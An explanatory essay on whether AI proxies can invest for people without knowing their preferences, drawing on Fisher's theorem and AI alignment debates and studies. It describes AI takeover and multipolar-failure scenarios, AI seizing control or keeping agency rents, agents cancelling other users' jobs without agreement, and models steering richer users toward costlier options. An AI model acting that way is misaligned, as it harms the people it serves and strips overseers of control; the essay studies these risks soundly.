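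Dai objected that knowing this might not help. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI can see that it is taking better positions, but can respond only by letting another AI make all the moves. That AI would have to aim directly at winning, regardless of how the player wanted to win. Christiano had already said he would have little time to continue, and the thread has no reply to this example. Chess may be harder than investing in one respect, because a position has no market price.

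Dai also worried that different goals need different resources. An unaligned AI might use up things humans would value to get things it values. If a proxy copies this strategy, its principal may work out what they want only after the proxy has used it up. Dai then withdrew the objection because Christiano meant the arrangement to be temporary, with people settling on better guidance within perhaps 1,000 years, before anyone had used most of the universe's resources.

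That reply works for distant galaxies but less well for things on Earth. If AI systems clear a rainforest in their first ten years to build factories, a principal who decides centuries later that the forest mattered most can't buy it back. The owners in Fisher's theorem don't have this problem, because they can exchange whatever the firm produces for whatever they want.

Dai also objected that some decisions may not be able to wait. Some researchers think that advanced civilizations might strike bargains without communicating, by each predicting what the other would do. A civilization might do better in such a bargain by committing before it has thought much about the others. The time to commit would then depend on how much thinking it has done, regardless of how many years have passed. An AI that thinks hard while competing for resources could use up the time its principal needed to decide.

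Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that only some kinds of thinking should matter. Working out how to cool computers better tells an AI almost nothing about other civilizations, so the bargains could wait. He did see a possible problem, which is that AI systems bargaining with each other on Earth might learn something relevant to bargains elsewhere. If so, people could forbid the competing AI to bargain with other worlds, and later replace it with an AI without that knowledge. Both the objection and the reply are speculative, but the objection shows that flexible resources may not be enough if the chance to use them well has passed.

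### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano developed the idea further in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). People need time to think, talk and resolve disagreements. Meanwhile, they compete for money and power, and he expects AI to make this competition faster and more complicated. Competition may push people to adopt whatever beliefs spread most easily or to hand control to whichever AI is available first. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but then they would have to halt economic development as well as war.

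Christiano proposed that people let AI systems compete for them. If Alice and Bob each have an AI that makes money, fights wars and keeps them safe, they can spend their time thinking. Once they know what they want, they can tell their AI systems how to use what the systems have gained.

This resembles Fisher's separation, but Fisher took the owner's preferences as given, while Christiano mainly wanted to stop the competition for resources from changing them. Even when Fisher's separation holds and a company's owners all agree on its investments, its advertising could still change what they want to buy.

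Persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob may need to talk to think well, but each also has a reason to manipulate the other. Either might rush to become smarter than the other, even if both would prefer to take their time. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time or agree not to manipulate each other, but Christiano had no clean solution and expected the result to be messy.

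He also saw a disadvantage in succeeding. Competition now limits the damage that careless people can do, because they tend to lose influence. If their resources no longer depended on how well they thought, they could devote enormous wealth to projects that nobody really liked. In the discussion, Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. Fisher's theorem leaves out this risk, since a larger fortune doesn't help an owner who spends it on a mistake.

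One commenter asked whether biological humans could think fast enough. If other AI systems were already launching spacecraft, people who spent decades deliberating might lose their chance to settle much of space. Christiano agreed that human deliberation would be slow, but he estimated that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by only about a billionth. He also expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. His best guess, though he didn't consider it very likely, was that people would quickly agree to protect those who were slow, then finish deliberating over years or decades.

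### What happens to the proceeds

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, published on March 31, 2021, Critch described companies that hand more and more of their management to AI. The fastest companies trade mostly with each other, and eventually they can produce nearly everything without human help. Their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

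Christiano asked why any company would do this if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate its work, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. If competition is intense enough, one can predict that all the machines will invest with maximum efficiency, but not what anyone will do with the proceeds. This is probably the closest passage in these debates to Fisher's theorem.

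Critch replied that organizations that plan only to acquire more resources tend to win against those that want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. The earlier two-owner example suggests where this advantage could come from. An owner who cared only about growth would invest $100, like the other two, because any further investment would earn less than the 10% available from lending. This owner would lend the remaining $50 and have $275 next year. The impatient owner, whose investment was just as good, would have only $55 because she consumed more this year.

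Christiano thought this advantage would grow very slowly. He estimated that if he saved 95% and the average owner saved 99%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (The fall is closer to a third if everyone earns the same return and the percentages are shares of investment income.) Taxes already transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He expected the cost of keeping humans safe and comfortable to be small compared with such an economy.

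Critch agreed that little would be lost in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a company that stopped to consult its board could fall behind. In his story, the boards tell their AI executives to act with fewer and fewer checks. Each board wishes they would all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of something like this, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humans die out this century.

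Christiano considered an AI misaligned if it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants, or if it won't return its owners' property unless they check on it every day. Shulman added that aligned AI advisers would warn governments if such a race threatened everyone's lives, and that a few governments were powerful enough to stop it. Much of the disagreement was therefore over whether a manager can remain faithful when competition leaves no time to consult the owner. The owner must also be able to collect the money, which depends partly on markets and ownership rights.

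Christiano had asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear. In the same discussion, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that companies had that goal even now. He wrote that they try to increase the value of their shares, which can leave shareholders worse off. A company might poison a shareholder, exploit one who is also a customer, or destroy a competitor in which a shareholder also owns shares. Hart and Zingales had made the same distinction between market value and shareholder welfare.

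An AI proxy could likewise increase its principal's resources while damaging other things the principal cares about. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano said that the AI should gather resources without causing harm that the user would consider serious. To do that, the AI has to know something about what the user values, so the strategy isn't completely independent of the user's preferences.

### Equal skill and unequal spending

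Even a perfect manager can't ensure that an owner's wealth keeps up with that of other owners. After a year in the two-owner example, the impatient owner has only 18% of the pair's combined wealth, although she invested as well as the patient one. She has lost nothing by her own standards, since she chose to consume early. But if influence over the future depends on how much each owner has left, the one who spends less gains influence.

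One of the eleven failures Christiano listed is that humans may devote a smaller share of their resources to influencing the future than an unaligned AI does. Suppose humans control 99% of resources and devote a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an unaligned AI controls 1% and devotes all of it. The humans then invest 9.9 units for every unit the AI invests. If both earn the same return, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, nine times its original share of resources.

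Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that wouldn't change the basic argument. Whether he is right depends on how the humans spend. In the table, they start with $99 and a rival starts with $1. Both earn 5% a year, and the rival reinvests everything.

| What the humans spend | The rival's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays at 1% |
| $3 at the end of every year | Rises toward 2.5% |
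| $89.10 at the start, then nothing | About 9% |
| 90% of each year's investment income | Reaches half after about 105 years and keeps rising |

At a 5% return, spending $3 a year forever has a present value of $60. The humans' wealth therefore grows in the long run as if they had started with $39 and spent nothing, and the rival's share never exceeds 2.5%. If investments earned 50% a year, the same spending would have a present value of $6, and the rival's share would rise only to about 1.1%. This supports Christiano's point that a fast-growing economy could support humans cheaply. But the result depends on the humans' spending staying far below their income. If they spend a constant share of a growing income, the rival's share rises every year.

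Christiano noted that a majority could also recover some of the loss by taxing people who save. Dai thought this treatment of the problem was "too glib." People might decide, after reflection, that they should have cared much more about the long-term future, and by then they would already have spent resources they wished they had kept. Fisher's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of regret, because someone still has to decide how much to consume while the owner's preferences are uncertain.

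### Values that compete better

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asked whether some values have an advantage even if everyone has an aligned AI. He distinguished labor from both the values that direct it and the things people value. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard supplies the labor and the parents supply the values. AI could similarly do nearly all the world's work and still serve human values, much as in Christiano's proposal.

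He thinks this could fail if a rival's values give it strategies that others can't copy. His main example is a rival that, like Shulman's Locusts, wants to consume resources as quickly as possible as an end in itself. Such a rival might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do that, because it would have nothing left to make them from.

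The difference between this 1% and Shulman's one part in a trillion matters a great deal. Suppose two civilizations start 10 light-years apart. With Shulman's figure, the slower one's starting position still protects it after 10 billion light-years. If it travels 1% more slowly, it falls 100 million light-years behind over that distance, and the faster side could surround it long before then. Carlsmith's 1% was only an illustration, and he said he wasn't an expert on the physics of space travel. Shulman had pointed out that the slower side could also burn resources to go faster, at least early on, when this would leave it with more in the end. The Locusts therefore gain an advantage only from burning that uses up more resources than it brings in.

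Carlsmith distinguished this problem from wasteful races, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to make a deal. A rival that values the waste itself has no such reason.

A commenter on the published talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defending territory in space would be easier than attacking it. Letting locust-like values compete freely might then lose about 20% of the future's value on average. In the talk, Carlsmith had said that people often assured him defense would have the advantage, and he seemed surprised by their confidence. The commenter agreed that serious precautions would be necessary if defense did not have the advantage.

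Other values could also be a disadvantage. A rival willing to lie and steal has options that an honest person doesn't. The fastest way to gain resources might involve suffering or exploitation that the principal would not allow. Dai had made a similar point in 2019, and suggested that an unaligned AI might choose such methods because people wouldn't copy them. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. As with the factory that pollutes a river, the manager has to know whether the owner would accept money made this way.

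One member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that bad values can be a handicap too, because a rival might have its own scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that he had an unfair advantage in the argument because he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. The rivals people actually face may not include the most dangerous one.

Another questioner asked whether competition might reward goodness, since companies succeed in a market by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. If AI systems that wanted staples and paperclips owned most of the wealth, companies would compete to supply those, and even a perfectly working market could do little for anyone else.

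Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. People might have to prevent anyone from creating agents with such values, or restrict military power and the settlement of space. He found these measures frightening, because whoever enforced them would need enough control to become a tyrant or to stop all further growth and learning.

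## Which conditions hold for people represented by AI, 2020 to 2026

Much of the debate about whether to gather resources first concerned the distant future, but people can already compare the conditions behind Fisher's theorem with existing markets and AI systems. None of the conditions holds completely, and each failure means an AI proxy has something different to learn about its principal.

### Insuring against AI

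Suppose a translator's future earnings are worth $600,000 today, and AI may halve that. In Fisher's market the translator could borrow against those earnings, but a real lender would worry about the same risk. In a market like Arrow's, the translator could buy a claim that pays only if AI takes the work, but nobody seems to sell such claims.

Shares in AI companies are the nearest substitute. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that fears a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main version, the jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household has 25% less to spend. Dividends from listed AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household is poorest, so the household will accept a higher price for them. If the jump has a 1% chance each year, AI shares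 cost about 27 times their annual dividends and other shares about 13 times. If the chance is 0.1%, both cost nearly the same multiple of their dividends.

The hedge is only partial because the household can't buy the assets that gain most, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that are private or don't exist yet. The model shows only that hedging could explain high prices for AI shares. Prices may instead be high because investors expect these companies to earn more.

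Shares are an even worse hedge for people with little money. If AI shares triple when AI halves the translator's earnings, the translator needs $150,000 of shares today to cover the $300,000 loss. A translator without savings would have to borrow it, and the main security for the loan would be the earnings at risk.

A lack of insurance can also make people disagree about whether to develop AI at all. Suppose that developing it has a 70% chance of multiplying a household's consumption by 2.1 and a 30% chance of cutting it by 25%. The logarithmic preferences in earlier examples score 1 on the standard scale of risk aversion. A household that scores 4 would value this gamble as much as a sure 8.5% gain. A household that scores 10 would value it the same as a sure 14% loss, so it would rather stop AI development. If both could trade claims on all AI capital, each could have 50% more consumption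 whatever happened, and both would want to go ahead.

These figures use Chen's assumptions but leave out the risk of extinction. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that the proposition about stopping AI is wrong if that risk is included.

Governments could make up for the missing insurance by taxing AI owners. In Chen's most extreme case, AI multiplies total output by ten but halves the household's consumption. A 30% tax would leave the household with three and a half times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. But the household would have to trust a future government to impose the tax.

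A proxy therefore needs information about how its principal earns a living. The translator may want more AI shares than someone who already owns part of an AI company. If the two owned a family firm together, they might also disagree about its investments, as the builder and the teacher did.

### Proxies that move prices

An AI system that invests for nearly everyone can't ignore how patient they are because, as Fisher saw, society as a whole has no one outside it to trade with.

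In the earlier closed community of five patient owners for every impatient one, the market rate was 10% and everyone invested $100. Suppose a single AI system now invests for all of them. The patient owners put a weight of 0.08 on this year's consumption and the impatient ones 0.8, for an average of 0.2. If the system knows this average, it can work out that $100 each is right, without knowing which owners are impatient. If it guesses 0.5 instead, it will invest only $50 each, and stop when another dollar would still earn about 56%. (A simple average works here because the owners have equal wealth and logarithmic preferences.)

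A proxy for most of humanity would therefore need to know less about each person than one might expect, but it would still need to know some of their preferences. People who haven't decided what they want may also not have decided how long they are willing to wait for it.

Many separate proxies could have the same effect if they shared a default. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve AI models to choose between portfolios with different average returns and standard deviations. All twelve were risk-averse when the instructions left the choice open, but how risk-averse they were varied by developer. The models ranked the portfolios consistently, but moving a portfolio to another place on the list, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another.

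Buchanan and Foster point out that such defaults are no longer a private matter when many people delegate their choices in the same market. They didn't measure the effect on prices, but Arrow's theory suggests that if proxies with the same cautious default managed most savings, dollars payable in a slump would become more expensive. A company manager who used those prices would then be following an AI developer's training choices as well as the savers' own caution.

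### When the measure leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an AI whose instructions cover only some of the things a person values. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as wealth, health and quiet. The person wants more of each, but all of them use up limited resources. The AI keeps changing the world to raise a measure that counts only some of the attributes.

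Their first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the measure will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the measure includes.

An example adapted from the philosopher Sven Neth shows what this can cost. Suppose a person has an amount *x* of wealth and *y* of quiet, neither of which can be less than zero, and wants *x* + *y* to be as large as possible. The resource limit is

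2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best choice is about 3.32 each of wealth and quiet, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes wealth alone will reduce quiet to zero and raise wealth to 4.25. The person's total then falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each.

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. If quiet could fall to −10 in the example, wealth would still rise only to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. Lowering the floor further would make the total worse, without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete measure can do unlimited damage in this way if and only if, for every level of well-being, the states within the resource limit that are at least that good form a compact set. Compactness means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction will make it either impossible or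 worse than the chosen level.

Market value doesn't have this problem if everything has a price. A factory that disturbed its neighbors would have to pay them for the lost quiet, so the loss would appear in its accounts. If quiet has no price, market value is an incomplete measure and the theorem may apply. The theorem also helps explain Dai's worry that a proxy could use up whatever its principal later turned out to want.

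In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the damage depends on how low the floor is, and a high one can protect people, as it did the person who started with 2 of each. It is too strong because it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though an incomplete measure can clearly do harm in those cases too.

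Neth suggests a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the measure is above its minimum now, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The person who starts with 3 of each meets this condition and the one who starts with 2 doesn't, which matches what happens to them. It is more useful for judging a proxy, because we can ask whether any gain in wealth would make up for losing, for example, all of one's friendships. But it still describes only where the AI ends up, so a measure that meets the condition may do good for years before it fails.

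*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that an AI with a complete list of what a person values can still do great harm if it gets the trade-offs between those values wrong. In the paper's example, an AI that counts wealth ten times as heavily as quiet chooses about 4.18 of wealth and 0.86 of quiet, for a total of 5.05, which is worse than the 6 that one of the people started with. The amount of harm depends heavily on which outcomes are possible.

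One remedy is to forbid the AI to change anything its measure omits. If the person starts with 3 each of wealth and quiet, and the AI must leave quiet alone, it can raise wealth to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, almost the best possible. But it may be hard for an AI to protect things nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can gain by regularly updating the measure to favor whatever matters most at the time, relative to the resources it requires. Combining the two methods gives the best outcome in their model.

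Neth objects that someone who can measure everything well enough to do this hardly needs a simplified measure. A more modest plan is to let the AI work until things seem to be getting worse, then stop it and try a better measure. The principal only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse, though the AI must allow people to switch it off. Under either plan, the principal has to check on the AI while it works. An AI that gathers wealth for decades before first consulting the principal could do the damage long before anyone notices.

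### One agent each or one for everyone

In Fisher's model, owners affect one another only through market prices. But AI agents already share computing budgets, calendars and group orders, which often have no price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether people in such situations do better with their own agents or with one shared agent.

The study used 77 scenarios of four kinds. In the first, researchers shared a limited budget for running AI jobs overnight; in the second, programmers competed to get their code into a release; in the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic; and in the fourth, groups placed a food order or booked a trip together. The study used up to five models in each setting and usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement. In the main comparison, each agent served one person and could message the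 others.

The table gives results for two models made by the AI company Anthropic. For the first two settings, it shows the value of the completed work as a share of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
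|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent for the whole group honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the shared AI budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen canceled or cut back other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could do well even when some of its members were treated badly.

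In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of the runs it ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that agents had to read their messages before checking out. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

Separate agents can do better than a single agent if someone organizes them. Teams of four or eight beat the single agent at sharing the AI budget when they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success of Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. But the fixes differed between settings, and agents that meet by chance may have no leader.

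The single agent had the advantage of knowing what everyone wanted, whereas the manager in Fisher's result can serve everyone without knowing this. A price for computing time might help, because each agent could then run only the jobs worth more than the price. But it would also favor users with more money, which would be a serious drawback at the clinic, where the most urgent patient may not be the richest.

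### Agency costs

The theorem also assumes a faithful manager. When an owner can't watch a manager closely, the owner may have to pay extra to make honest work worthwhile. Economists call this extra pay an agency rent, and it is one of the costs of employing someone whose interests differ from one's own. For example, if someone would manage a shop for $100,000 but the owner has to pay $130,000 to stop them from cheating, the agency rent is $30,000.

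Hanson and Christiano disagreed about what this means for AI. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and some of them seek influence for themselves. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents, and thought economic research gave strong evidence against them. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough, and that humans could keep getting richer while AI systems gained a larger share of influence over the future.

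Suppose people own $100 of capital that earns 5% a year, and the AI systems that manage it keep half a percentage point of that return for themselves. Both groups reinvest everything they earn. After a century the AI systems own 38% of the total, and after about 145 years they own half. By then the people's own wealth has grown almost 600-fold. In Fisher's theory they have done very well, but if they care about their share of influence, they have lost half of it.

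Economic research may also offer little insight into the worst cases, because most models assume that the owner knows everything the manager could do. The economist Daniel Garrett noted that a model without this assumption is easy to write. In his version, someone rewards an AI for cutting carbon emissions, and the AI finds a chemical reaction that cuts them but kills everyone. The result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't help anyone judge how likely such surprises are.

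Most of these models also assume that courts can enforce contracts. The owner's claim on the profits is worthless if the AI can ignore the courts. People would presumably stop hiring AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement, if they found out in time.

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an agent secretly chooses which AI model and how much computing to use on a task. A client who sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent saved money by using a weaker model, so the client has to pay more for better results.

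*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn uses an AI system. The AI takes its instructions from the manager, who has their own costs and incentives, so it might serve the client badly even if it obeys perfectly.

### Agents with other people's money

AI agents have quickly become better at running simple businesses. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* (The Decoder) reports that the shop made a profit with newer models and better tools, but that people could still manipulate the models.

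In December 2025 Anthropic had Claude agents represent both buyers and sellers in a market for its employees' belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals, for goods that ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Before trading, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, the lowest prices they would accept and how they wanted to negotiate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. An agent needs this information to choose someone's possessions, but wouldn't need it to choose the investment with the highest market value.

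Knowing more about the principal can even make an agent less faithful. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented people and asked the models to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programs. The requests and the available options were the same for everyone. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer people. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, including a gap of $284 a month for health insurance.

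A richer person may well want a better seat, so this alone doesn't prove that the models served anyone badly. The clearest failures came when users asked for the cheapest flight. In response, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights costing an average of $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

Either setting a maximum price in dollars or hiding financial information nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models. Hiding other details, such as the person's job, mostly left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. The experiment covered single conversations with invented users, so it can't show how often real customers overpay.

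Agents can also reveal private information about the people they represent. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a written description of a customer. A seller could work out almost exactly how much the customer would pay from the conversation alone, although the agent never stated the amount.

These results suggest that Fisher's separation has a practical use even when people know what they want. A proxy that can choose investments by market value doesn't need to read its principal's emails, so it has less information to misuse or reveal to the other side.

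### Whose attitude to risk?

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes making AI systems cautious about their own resources. Suppose an AI wants something its developers didn't intend and has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it cares only about its average winnings, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to get it to cooperate, while a cautious AI would settle for much less.

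The proposal gives the AI a utility from wealth *w* of

1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

This is the same exponential utility that Smith's farmer has, but with a risk tolerance of $100 instead of $40. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day spread over time. The plan fails if the AI is more confident of seizing control than of being paid, as a very powerful one might be.

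The AI is cautious about its own pay, but it would be a mistake to apply that caution to a client's money. For example, an investment with an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $200 is as bad as a certain loss of $131 under the AI's own utility function, but it is worth about $398 to a client with a risk tolerance of $100,000. If the AI used its own utility function to invest for this client, it would turn down an investment the client should want.

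How people pay the AI may determine whether its own attitude to risk affects how it invests for them. If it charges a fixed fee, its income doesn't depend on the client's investments, so its own caution gives it no reason to avoid risk for the client. An AI paid a share of the profits has the same reason to invest too little as the company managers who owned large stakes in their firms.

The proxy should therefore use the principal's attitude to risk for the portfolio and, as Smith's theorem implies, for investments whose risks nobody can trade.

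A person's attitude to risk is hard to learn. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their choices in 13 new pairs when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given their instructions. Two earlier choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions.

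When people had to pick one of the two AI versions to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. Some of the AI's errors may reflect people's inconsistent choices rather than poor understanding, but a proxy that gets a quarter of its principal's choices wrong should be careful with large and irreversible ones.

Once someone has settled on an attitude to risk, developers can probably train an AI to follow it. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to have preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched those levels closely. That doesn't help when the AI represents a baby, or an adult who expects to change their mind. Somebody then has to choose a default, and the person represented may later wish it had been different.

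### What the proxy has to learn

The table lists the conditions from the opening section, with one more for resources that people share without a price.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | What the proxy must learn from its principal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can borrow and lend at one rate | The best investment depends on when the principal needs money | Savings, debts, borrowing limits and coming expenses |
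| People can trade every risk | Principals value the same project differently | How they earn a living, what else they own, how cautious they are and what they believe about risks nobody can trade |
| Proxies are price-takers | Their choices change interest rates and the price of risk | How patient and cautious they are, so that proxies can work out the average across everyone they represent |
| The principal can buy and sell everything they value | The proxy may use up things that money can't replace | What those things are, how much wealth they are worth and whether life is getting better or worse |
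| The principal doesn't mind how the proxy makes money | The proxy may profit from harm the principal would have paid to prevent | Which harms matter and how much profit to give up to avoid them |
| Proxies affect one another only through prices | They may waste shared resources or override other people's wishes | How urgent each request is and what compromises are acceptable |
| The proxy is faithful and the principal can collect the proceeds | The gains may go to the AI, its supplier or someone who manipulates it | Firm limits, such as a maximum price, but the principal must also be able to check on the proxy and stop it |
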